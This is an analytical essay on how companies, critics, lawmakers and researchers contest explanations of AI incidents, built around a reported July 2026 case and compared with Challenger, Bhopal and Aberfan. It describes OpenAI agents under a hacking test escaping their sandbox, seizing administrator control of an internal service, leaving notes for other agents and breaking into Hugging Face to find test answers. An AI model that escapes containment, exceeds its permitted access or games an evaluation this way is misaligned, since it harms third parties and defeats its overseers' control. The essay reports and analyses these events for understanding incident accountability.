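# How AI incidents are contested and reinterpreted by interested parties

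## What an AI incident is and who has a stake in explaining it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence system causes harm. Most people who explain an incident to the public gain or lose depending on which explanation is accepted, so they often give the same incident different names.

In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its AI models could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. The models escaped their closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. OpenAI (2026) called this "an unprecedented cyber incident". Axios (2026) ran the headline *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot*. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026)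 quotes Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits, who called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and writes of OpenAI's statement that "the apology doubles as an advertisement".

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, has published definitions that governments can adopt. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, drafted them with a group of experts after a survey of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws. In their definition, an AI incident is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four harms:

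- injury to people's health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violation of human rights, or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. This includes near misses, which are events that could have become incidents but did not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeated both definitions, and the OECD was still using the two categories to sort media-reported events in February 2026 (OECD, 2026).

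Perset and Aranda clarify two points that bear on the Hugging Face breach. Harm can arise while a company is still developing a system, so an internal test can produce an incident, and financial and reputational damage to an organization counts as harm to property. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and that staff had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. That is enough for an incident, but probably not for what the OECD calls a serious AI incident, which requires something like a death, a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to property. But Perset and Aranda leave the threshold of seriousness to each jurisdiction, and someone who focuses on the million-odd models and datasets on the platform could argue that the incident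 was serious.

An ordinary hazard occurred about six weeks before agents got into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company noticed in late May that an agent had gained internet access against the rules of its test. A warning shot, by contrast, is an incident of limited harm that people take as evidence that much worse ones are possible. People who use the term accept that the damage was small and base their argument on what it could have been.

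The OECD wording leaves the cause open. "Development, use or malfunction" covers a careless engineer as well as a model that behaves in ways nobody wanted, and two people can agree that an incident took place while disagreeing about everything that led to it. (Laws that oblige companies to report incidents use narrower definitions, which differ from one another.)

### The terms of the dispute

An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model takes an action, such as running a command, receives the result, and chooses the next action, repeating this until it reaches its goal or someone stops it. One instruction can therefore lead to a long chain of steps that no person chose individually. Hugging Face's log of the intrusion contained more than 17,000 events.

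A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. The one behind the breach, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks that each require an agent to find a way to exploit a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. KQED reports that OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about how well it could. Such a test depends heavily on the sandbox, a computing environment that keeps the system under test away from outside networks. OpenAI's sandboxes are isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions and limit their effect on anything else.

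Two further terms, misalignment and containment failure, describe different faults. A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or uses means that its developers or users did not want. A containment failure occurs when the technical and organizational measures for confining a system fail. One event can involve both. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) saw "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure, on top of the misalignment".

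An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their leading models closed, so customers can use them only through services the companies control. During the breach, Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Its staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on their own machines. Openness also worries AI safety advocates. Perrigo (2026) notes in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that users can sometimes strip the guardrails from an open model.

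### Who gains and who loses

Interests in the breach varied, even within the AI industry, though Axios reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, hoped it would unite the industry "because everyone's interests are very aligned".

OpenAI had the most at stake. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued the company on September 29. The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). The company also has a reason under criminal law to care how the incident is described. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus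 Hutchins says the offense is knowingly hacking a website. An account in which the models acted without direction therefore helps OpenAI on that point.

The effect of that account on customers is less clear. Jake Williams of IANS Research, who suspected that OpenAI's own controls had failed, asked why any enterprise would trust the company with sensitive data again. But the account could also help OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, was in Washington that week to push for a fast rollout of the company's latest model, and Klonick points to an upcoming public share sale. She also notes that OpenAI enrolled its victim in a program that gives defenders access to its models. However, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* pointed out that OpenAI's own safety framework commits it to halt development of a model with "critical" hacking ability until adequate safeguards exist. The more capable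 OpenAI makes its models sound, the harder it is to explain why it did not halt development.

Anthropic, a direct competitor, gains when a rival's controls look poor. It loses if the public decides that all the leading companies test dangerous systems carelessly, or that the filters on closed models left a victim without help. Anthropic has also lobbied for restrictions on open models, according to Platformer, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company does not want them banned as a category.

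Hugging Face was a victim, but it also had to explain its own security lapse, which is easier to forgive if the attacker was extraordinary. Its business also depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the breach proved that AI safety "will be solved in the open, collaboratively". *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company also asked for $100 million worth of computing power and the full record of what the agents did. Within days, the chipmaker Nvidia had assembled more than 40 organizations in an alliance for open security tools, which Platformer judged to be mostly a lobbying effort. Heather Ceylan, the security chief at the software company Box, thought the joint announcement by OpenAI and Hugging Face was too clean, saying that "both companies look great".

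Security firms sell protection, so alarm helps their sales. Executives from Illumio and Arkose Labs warned Axios of attacks that would outpace defenders. But Andrew Jones of Adaptive Security told the same outlet that limiting what agents can reach and logging what they do already helps, and the assessments that played the incident down most came from Guido and Williams, who also work in security. People whose work is finding faults in other companies' controls also have a reason to blame those controls. Security professionals also disagreed about whether a crime had occurred. *The guardrails problem just played out on both sides*, on the vendor blog ThreatDown, opened with "No hacker. No threat actor. No crime.", while Hutchins spoke of "felony computer hacking".

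Legislators can use a vivid event to advance a bill, and they risk blame if they ignore it and something worse follows. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of OpenAI's announcement. Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory independent testing and mandatory disclosure of security incidents, as Combs (2026) reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*.

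Safety campaigners had predicted this sort of escape for years and stood to gain credibility, attention and presumably donations. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, used the breach to renew a call for an international ban on superintelligence. That call is much less persuasive if the breach was ordinary bad engineering, though the case for conventional regulation would still hold.

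Skeptics of AI risk face the reverse problem, since a model that really did plan and carry out an attack unprompted would count against their arguments. The journalist Higgins (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that some observers took the breach as proof that could "end the debate with skeptics", but he thought OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents. People who are skeptical about the machines can still judge the company harshly. Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, called OpenAI's announcement "a masterclass in branding and marketing" and said she would have expected someone to go to prison.

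Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that company framing spreads because "journalists are on deadline", and the outlet found that national media had mostly adopted the press release's wording. Some writers also have personal ties to AI companies. Platformer's columnist discloses a fiancé who works at Anthropic. Helen Toner, who once sat on OpenAI's board, argued in Toner (2026), *the Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, that the breach exposed a blind spot in AI policy.

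Outside evaluators also have something to lose, even though they look neutral. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion, and the research organizations METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behavior. Such evaluators depend on the developer for access to the evidence and perhaps for future work, but a soft report would damage their reputation with everyone else. CrowdStrike was also a member of the Nvidia alliance, alongside Hugging Face.

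None of this makes any of their accounts false. Hugging Face's first statement blamed an autonomous AI agent, which was convenient for Hugging Face, and OpenAI confirmed it five days later. The Platformer columnist dismissed the publicity-stunt theory because OpenAI lost control of its models, they hacked a partner, and the company did not notice for days. Those reasons do not depend on a fiancé's employer. A party's interest is a reason to check its account for omissions, and it also helps in weighing what the account includes. OpenAI's concession in August that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response is better evidence of missed warnings than the same charge from a competitor would be, because the concession helped OpenAI's critics.

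### Frames, and four separate questions

A frame is a way of describing an event that selects some facts and implies a cause, a culprit and a remedy. Comparisons make frames easy to see. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, compared the incident to a student who is locked in a room with orders to misbehave, gets out over the weekend and breaks into the teacher's house for the answer key. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for regulation of technology companies, compared it to a chemical that eats through its container and spills into the neighborhood. Klonick wrote that "someone left the door open".

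All three comparisons fit the main facts. A student has intentions, so the listener thinks about how clever and disobedient the student is. A chemical has no intentions, so only the manufacturer can be blamed. The open door leaves the listener little to be impressed by. A framing contest is a struggle between parties over which of these descriptions people will accept.

A frame combines answers to four questions that are useful to consider separately: what happened, how serious it was, what caused it, and who must act.

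Records can settle most disputes about what happened, if someone releases them. OpenAI wrote on July 21 that its own security team had discovered the activity. Axios relayed a Reuters report in which sources said the company noticed only after the FBI had been notified. OpenAI's later timeline puts the decisive alert on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. So both accounts may well be true, since OpenAI's staff could have found the activity themselves after the FBI had been notified.

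An AI incident's seriousness can be judged by the harm it did or by the harm it showed to be possible. Scientific American called the disclosed damage limited and, in the same article, quoted an expert who expected the breach to look in retrospect like "an inflection point in AI safety". People who use different measures can agree on the facts and still disagree about how serious an incident was.

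The social scientist Hannes Cools told NPR that "it is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards". In the same report, Shea-Blymyer saw the highest level of autonomy yet in a language model's use for hacking. These statements are compatible, because the breach required both OpenAI's decision to reduce the safeguards and the agents' uninstructed choice of a target. Calling one of them *the* cause is partly a judgment about which of them someone should have prevented.

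The question of who must act covers both liability for the harm already done and the duty to prevent the next case. People who agree on the earlier questions can still disagree on this one. Delangue and Miotti were both struck by how capable the models were, but Delangue concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI, while Miotti wanted an international ban. Klonick, who thought the models' powers were oversold, asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent audits of testing practices and liability for harm to third parties. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, argued in *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that only clear liability might make companies slow down. Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, focused on potential victims, whose boards he said should ask whether they could spot an AI in their network and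 shut it down fast. OpenAI promised stricter controls of its own and added that the risks "will require the attention of the whole industry", which extends the duty well beyond the company whose models did it.

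## How earlier technological disasters were interpreted

Until the late 1970s, engineers did almost all the work of explaining why a technology had failed. Social scientists then took up the subject and asked why organizations had let the failure happen, as *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) recounts. Their theories differ over whether accidents come with warnings, whether better management could prevent them, and how much blame anyone deserves. People arguing about AI incidents take much the same positions.

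### Missed warnings and unlucky combinations

In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), the British sociologist Barry Turner compared the reports of public inquiries into three disasters that together killed about 200 people. They were the slide of a coal tip onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a collision between a train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in England, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man.

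Turner's *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) divided disasters into stages. An organization begins with beliefs about hazards and precautions to match. During what Turner called the incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate without anyone noticing or understanding them. Then something happens that nobody can overlook, such as a mine-waste tip sliding after heavy rain. After the rescue and a later inquiry, people revise their beliefs and precautions.

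Turner wanted to know why the contradicting events go unnoticed for so long. In all three cases he found rigid institutional beliefs and a habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders. At Aberfan, local officials had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school three years before the slide. He also found what he called decoy phenomena, problems that people understand and deal with while a more dangerous one develops. *Disaster Incubation*, an essay on Turner's term, describes this as an interaction of cognitive and sociological factors.

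If Turner is right, people could in principle have prevented any disaster that gave warnings, though he thought this was often very hard in practice. OpenAI's discovery in late May that an agent had gained internet access is the kind of warning he had in mind. But an investigator who already knows the outcome can easily pick the one relevant alarm out of hundreds that came to nothing, so a list of missed warnings isn't enough to show that anyone was careless.

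The American sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that every accident has warnings of this kind. He prepared a paper for the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and in *Normal accident at three Mile Island*, Perrow (1981) called accidents without such warnings "normal accidents". In Downer's summary of Perrow, moisture leaking from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled cold water for the cooling system. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. A relief valve then failed to move, while its indicator light showed that it had. Each of these faults was ordinary, but the operators could not make sense of the combination in time to protect the reactor's core.

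In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow blamed accidents on two properties of the system. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly and automatically that nobody has time to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because somebody can stand in for an absent teacher. A dam is tightly coupled, so the failure of one part brings down others. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow concluded that serious accidents there are "normal", by which he meant inevitable rather than frequent. Since no manager or operator could prevent them all, he proposed abandoning nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

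People soon applied Perrow's theory more widely than he did. MIT Technology Review's *Normal Accidents* (2000), a notice of the book's second edition, said that the Bhopal, Chernobyl and space shuttle Challenger disasters had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Downer reports that Perrow counted none of the three as a normal accident.

### Ordinary practice and honest error

After an accident, investigators usually compare what people did with what the manual required. Brian Wynne's article "Unruly Technology" (1988) explains why this comparison misleads. Staff in every working system adapt official rules to local circumstances, and their informal rules keep the system running. In a passage that Downer quotes, Wynne describes experts as "operating with far greater levels of ambiguity" than the strict rule-following that outsiders imagine. An accident draws attention to the gap between manual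 and practice, which then looks like misconduct even though similar gaps exist at plants where nothing has gone wrong. Finding that staff broke a rule therefore explains little about an accident until someone checks whether safer organizations follow that rule.

Downer's main example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot section of fuselage at 24,000 feet over Hawaii on April 28, 1988. A flight attendant died, but the pilots landed the plane. US investigators called the airline's maintenance program "deficient". Aloha answered that it had followed every federal requirement and that the report made its practices look atypical. This is the kind of dispute one would expect from Wynne's argument.

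Downer was more interested in why Boeing's engineers had thought such a failure impossible. They had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels bounded by straps meant to stop tears from spreading, and they believed that inspectors would find any fatigue crack long before it reached 40 inches. In tests, the skin flapped open safely when they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurized section, and half a fuselage developed no major cracks after being pressurized 150,000 times, twice the number of flights in its design life. But that fuselage was new, properly glued and dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had flown for years in salty air, and had faulty bonding that let water in between the metal sheets. Tiny cracks along a row of rivets suddenly joined into one longer than 40 inches, which the straps could not stop.

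Downer calls this an epistemic accident, which happens because a technical assumption turns out to be false, although people had good reasons to hold it. Unlike a normal accident, it will probably happen again in the same way, in every machine built on the same assumption, until somebody finds the error. Epistemic accidents also teach engineers something new and are more likely in highly innovative systems.

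Advanced AI is innovative, so a developer could easily say that its incident was of this kind and that nobody could have known. Downer expects people to use the idea to deny blame, and he offers no simple rule for telling honest error from negligence. It helps to check whether the assumption had already failed on a small scale. Boeing's tests had repeatedly confirmed its assumption, whereas OpenAI already had the warning from late May.

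### Causal stories and the politics of crisis

Political scientists have studied how people use explanations. *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Stone, 2022), first published in 1989, sorts explanations of social problems by whether anyone guided the action and whether anyone intended the result.

| | Harm intended | Harm not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Unguided action** | Mechanical: a machine or a person under orders carries out someone else's design | Accidental: weather, fate, machines that run amok |
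| **Purposeful action** | Intentional: someone knowingly causes the harm | Inadvertent: carelessness, neglect, unforeseen side effects |

*Developing Causal Stories*, a chapter of a policy textbook, gives floods and hurricanes as examples of accidental causes, and companies that chose profit over pollution control as an example of intentional ones.

Stone was mostly interested in how people try to move a problem from one category of cause to another. Campaigners push it from accident toward intention, because intentional harm has a culprit who can be made to stop, pay or face punishment. The accused call the harm an accident or, if nobody believes that, inadvertent, preferably an unforeseeable side effect rather than the result of carelessness. A successful causal story also gives someone the authority to fix the problem and creates alliances among those it describes as victims. Stone thought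 complex explanations like Perrow's would do poorly in politics, since they offer nobody to hold responsible and no obvious place to intervene.

Her table lists "machines that run amok" as accidents. The lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company knew its agents were running amok, which would make the event a case of carelessness or worse rather than an accident.

In *Conclusions* (2008), the last chapter of a book on the aftermath of crises, Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell argue that a crisis disrupts the ideas that had made existing policies and authorities seem legitimate, and that rivals then compete to supply new ones. They developed this into a model in "Crisis Exploitation" (2009). In it, the parties disagree about how significant the event was. Some deny that anything extraordinary happened, some see a serious threat and defend existing policy against it, and others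 see proof that policy has to change. They also disagree about whether the cause lay outside the system or within it, since an outside cause protects whoever was in charge. The outcome affects both office-holders' careers and the survival of their policies, and the effects on the two can differ.

The article draws on fifteen cases. Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, gained from his handling of the Elbe floods in August 2002 and narrowly won re-election a month later. The Spanish government blamed the Basque separatist group ETA for the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, and it lost an election three days after the attack, as evidence of Islamist responsibility came out. Leaders tended to do better when they had not been in office long, when they already had good relations with the press, and when an expert commission rather than a political body led the inquiry. The three researchers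 offered these patterns as hypotheses, which seems right because they did not choose the cases at random. Applying the model to companies also requires caution, since companies answer to customers, investors and courts instead of voters. But the finding about inquiries probably still applies, as a company also has reason to care who investigates it.

### The loss of Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Investigators and scholars have given three main explanations, each based on different evidence.

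The best-known explanation of the Challenger disaster is physical. Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters was built in segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings sealing each joint. Pressure at ignition bent the joints and widened the gaps, so the rings had a fraction of a second to spring outward and fill them. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and the air at launch was 36°F, 15 degrees colder than at any earlier shuttle launch. Photographs showed black smoke coming from a joint of the right booster within a second of ignition, and a flame in the same area about a minute later. Salvage crews recovered a piece of the booster with a hole burned through it. At a televised hearing, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission under William Rogers, clamped a piece of O-ring material in iced water and showed that it did not spring back. This explanation implies that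 NASA should improve the joint and not launch in the cold until it has done so.

The Rogers Commission accepted that the seal had failed, though it blamed the joint's design and treated cold as one of several factors. The testimony, memos and flight records it collected also supported a second explanation, a flawed decision process. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F. After NASA managers challenged the recommendation, Thiokol's managers conferred among themselves and reversed it. The NASA officials who gave final approval did not know of the objection.

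The people on that call had also made the mistake of comparing only the flights on which O-rings had suffered heat damage, and among those flights temperature did not seem to matter. When the Commission added the flights without damage, it found that damage had occurred on three of the 20 flights with joints at 66°F or warmer, and on all four with joints at 63°F or colder. Besides a new joint, the Commission recommended a separate safety office, changes to the shuttle program's management and a flight schedule that NASA had the resources to keep.

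The sociologist Diane Vaughan reached a third explanation from much of the same archive. She began *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) expecting to show that managers had knowingly broken safety rules under pressure to launch. She changed her mind after finding in the documents that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, which included the formal waivers that critics had taken for violations. The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When damage appeared, engineers analyzed it, concluded that a margin of safety remained, and formally accepted the risk. They then judged the next case of damage against that looser standard. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who objected on the evening before the launch had helped to set the standard, and they could not produce the kind of numbers that NASA's culture required for overturning it.

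Her remedy is harder to carry out. If the managers were conforming to their organization, their replacements would probably decide the same way, so the remedy has to change the budgets, schedules and structures that more senior people control.

Later events offer a partial test of the two explanations. No later shuttle failed at a booster joint, so the engineering remedy seems to have worked. But in 2003 Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, after a piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit its wing during launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept it. Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation and wrote about the parallel in its report. Her explanation, unlike the seal explanation, would predict the same pattern recurring with different hardware. Columbia is good evidence for her explanation, though two accidents at one agency cannot show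 how common the pattern is elsewhere.

In the second edition of his book, Perrow objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture neglected power. He thought a good explanation should include the fact that managers had overruled engineers. Downer argues from the opposite direction that engineers always work with unresolved doubts, so attributing a disaster to an ignored doubt misunderstands engineering. His warning about hindsight is fair, but it seems less convincing for Challenger than for Aloha. The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had named the part and the danger of cold, which is much more specific than the usual disagreement among engineers.

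### Bhopal and what each party learned

The three explanations of Challenger are largely compatible, since all include the failed seal. After the disaster in Bhopal, India, the parties disagreed about what had physically happened. On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the reaction released a toxic cloud that killed thousands of people.

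Union Carbide eventually argued that a disgruntled worker had connected a water hose to the tank. Ashok Kalelkar, a consultant for the company, presented the case in 1988. He pointed to a missing pressure gauge and altered plant logs, and argued that water from a routine washing of the pipes could not have reached the tank. A committee of Indian government scientists had earlier suspected the washing and criticized the plant's design and the storage of so much of the chemical for so long.

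In Stone's categories, sabotage is an intentional act by one employee, while poor design and maintenance are neglect by the company. Sabotage, even if it happened, would leave much of the disaster unexplained. The tank's refrigeration was off, the scrubber for neutralizing escaping gas was on standby, and the flare tower for burning it was out of service. If all of these had been running, a worker with a hose might have done much less harm. A $470 million settlement in 1989 ended the main civil case before any court had tried the question of cause. In 2010 an Indian court convicted seven of the subsidiary's former managers of causing death by negligence.

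*Learning from Disaster: Risk Management after Bhopal* (1994), edited by Sheila Jasanoff, who studies the role of science in law and politics, examines the responses to the 1984 gas leak in India. Different parties drew different lessons without needing to agree on what caused the leak, and these lessons depended heavily on the laws and institutions they already had. The US Congress gave communities a right to information about toxic chemicals nearby, which suited an American tradition of public disclosure. India passed a broad environmental protection law, and its courts developed a stricter form of liability for hazardous industries. Chemical companies adopted a voluntary safety code.

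### Where the search for causes stops

*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990) describes several then-recent disasters as conjunctions of many causes, each "necessary but singly insufficient". Challenger might well have survived its launch if the weather had been warmer, the booster joint had been stronger, or the recommendation against launching had not been reversed. Investigators can trace such causes back almost indefinitely, from the joint to the booster contract to the budget Congress approved, so they have to stop somewhere.

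In *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argues that identifying the cause of an accident depends on a pragmatic "stop-rule" for ending the analysis. Investigators stop when they reach something familiar that seems to explain the harm and that somebody knows how to fix. Where they stop also depends on the purpose of the inquiry. A prosecutor is likely to stop at a person who could have acted differently, and an engineer at a part that needs a new design.

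*Perspectives on Human Error* reports that interested parties in fields from aviation to medicine commonly blame individuals at the "sharp end", such as pilots, operators or nurses in direct contact with the process, and describe the rest of the system as sound. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the position of such individuals in automated systems the "moral crumple zone". *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) compared national accident investigation boards and found that the choice of stop rule, which determines when investigators stop looking for further causes, was arbitrary. The causes a report emphasizes therefore depend largely on the investigators' method and their own, often unstated, assumptions.

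Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel tested this idea on eight investigation manuals in 2009. Every manual contained what they call a complex linear model of accidents, in which chains of causes and failed barriers lead to the harm. Investigators who follow such a manual find the sorts of causes it lists, and those are usually the problems that people then try to fix. The researchers summed this up as "what you look for is what you find". The MIT Technology Review notice had described the same thing, though not as a criticism, when it reported that investigators now look for the unexpected interactions in Perrow's theory and often find them.

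According to a series by IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, practical limits such as time, resources and political pressure also narrow an inquiry, even when the people in charge promise to investigate everything.

People are especially likely to explain new kinds of accident with old models. Reiman and Rollenhagen observe that a major accident can disprove an organization's model of safety, but only until someone explains the accident in hindsight as fitting an existing model. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008) estimated that investigation methods typically lag 20 years or more behind changes in technology and organizations, because people update them only when they can no longer ignore the methods' failure to explain new accidents. The first investigators of AI incidents have mostly borrowed their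 methods from neighboring fields. A security company will look for unguarded credentials and network paths, while an alignment researcher will look for evidence of the AI's goals. Both will probably find something, so the conclusion depends partly on who investigates.

### What evidence can rule out

Some accounts of a disaster are still better than others. Even Downer, who doubts more strongly than most that engineers can ever know their machines completely, writes that "not all knowledge-claims are equal". The history of accidents supports him, since physical evidence has repeatedly ruled out explanations that powerful people preferred.

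Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, crashed into the Mediterranean in the first four months of 1954. Investigators could not identify the cause of the first crash, and the airline returned its remaining Comets to service with modifications to address suspected faults. After the second crash, the authorities grounded the Comet. Engineers then pressurized a complete fuselage in a water tank until it burst from metal fatigue. The recovered wreckage showed the same kind of failure, starting at the corners of openings in the cabin, where stress was concentrated. Together, the test and the wreckage ruled out the other explanations for the crashes.

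At Aberfan, Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, told reporters that a previously unknown natural spring had caused the slide. The spring existed, but it was marked on maps, and villagers remembered the stream. The tribunal blamed the Coal Board, and Robens conceded its fault at the hearings. The Rogers Commission considered the Challenger shuttle's main engines, fuel tank and cargo, as well as sabotage, before concluding that a booster joint had failed. The photographs and debris gave it good reason to rule out the other causes.

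Documents can also rule out explanations, as they did with Vaughan's first hypothesis. She could not learn everything the managers were thinking from the records she read, but they showed that the supposed violations were part of NASA's procedures.

Evidence is much less useful for settling how far back to trace an accident's cause. Challenger's burned booster shows that the joint leaked, but it cannot show whether the joint, the conference call or NASA's culture should be called the cause. That choice depends partly on what one hopes to prevent, and people who have all the facts can still reasonably disagree about it. An explanation of why an accident happened must still fit what physically happened, so an error about the physical event can undermine everything built on it.

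All of this depends on someone recovering the evidence and letting others examine it. At Bhopal, Union Carbide complained that Indian authorities had kept its investigators from interviewing plant workers for about a year. The company's critics, in turn, distrusted a sabotage finding by its own consultant. The Aloha pilots landed their aircraft, so investigators could study the cracks. If the plane had disappeared over the ocean, Downer writes, other aircraft would surely have failed in the same way.

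## How companies' first accounts are issued and revised

At first, only Hugging Face and OpenAI could examine the evidence of the July 2026 breach, so the public learned about it from them in stages. Hugging Face published a first statement on July 16. OpenAI published a full technical report on August 26, and three outside researchers published their own report the same day. By then, several early claims had changed.

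A company may change its account because it has learned something new, is admitting something it left out, or has chosen to stress a different part of the same facts. Companies tend to say they have learned more, while critics tend to suspect the company was hiding something. Knowing what evidence the company had when it made the earlier statement can help distinguish these explanations.

### The events and when the public heard of them

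Most of the dates in this chronology come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event | First public account |
|---|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write their first file to a shared software service inside OpenAI's research network | August 26 |
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves a note there, asking other agents for a missing file | August 5 |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an OpenAI team notices an agent with forbidden internet access | August 5 (the access); August 26 (that a team noticed) |
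| June 26 | Agents under test gain administrator control of the service | August 5 |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue | August 26 |
| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashes the service; OpenAI investigates, repairs it and clears out the agents' messages | August 5 |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests; agents regain internet access and start a new message board | August 5 and 26 |
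| July 9–13 | Agents take over an outside application and use it to break into Hugging Face | July 16; exact dates in late July |
| July 17 | OpenAI, unaware of its role, asks Hugging Face whether OpenAI's own data is affected | August 5 |
| July 19–20 | An alert leads OpenAI to its agents, and a day later to the link with Hugging Face | Late July, through Reuters; August 5, from OpenAI |

The events before July 9 did not become public until August, so in July the story seemed to begin with the attack. The date of the attack also depends on which events are counted. Hugging Face counted from July 9, when the agents were working through an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. OpenAI gave July 11–13 as the dates of the break-in to Hugging Face's own production systems.

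OpenAI also found that on May 26, about six weeks before the July breach, its agents had used leaked credentials of Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform during an unrelated task. OpenAI had no evidence of a link between the two incidents.

### Six weeks of statements

When Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it said that it did not know which model had attacked it and that it was still checking whether the intruder had reached customer data. It suggested that the attacker had used either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions. Both guesses were wrong, because the attackers were a developer's own models, running with their filters off for a test.

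OpenAI acknowledged its involvement on July 21 in a post titled *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. It called its findings preliminary but wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym, the hacking test. According to the post, the models had gone into Hugging Face's database for test solutions. OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had already released, and "an even more capable pre-release model".

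People in the industry soon asked for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to another AI company, wanted a detailed transcript. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who later became one of the three outside investigators, posted 13 points to explore, including whether the two models had colluded. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters on July 23 that the company was still investigating, and the next day OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. On July 25 Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly urged OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

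Hugging Face then published a much fuller post-mortem. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes its summary. Hugging Face staff had recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions. The only customer content the attacker opened was five datasets, which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a related test, CyberGym. In the summary, Hugging Face also called the whole intrusion "an attempt to cheat the evaluation". *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the post-mortem to July 27. A later Fortune article gives July 29, but that is probably a mistake, since OpenAI linked to the post-mortem in an update dated July 28.

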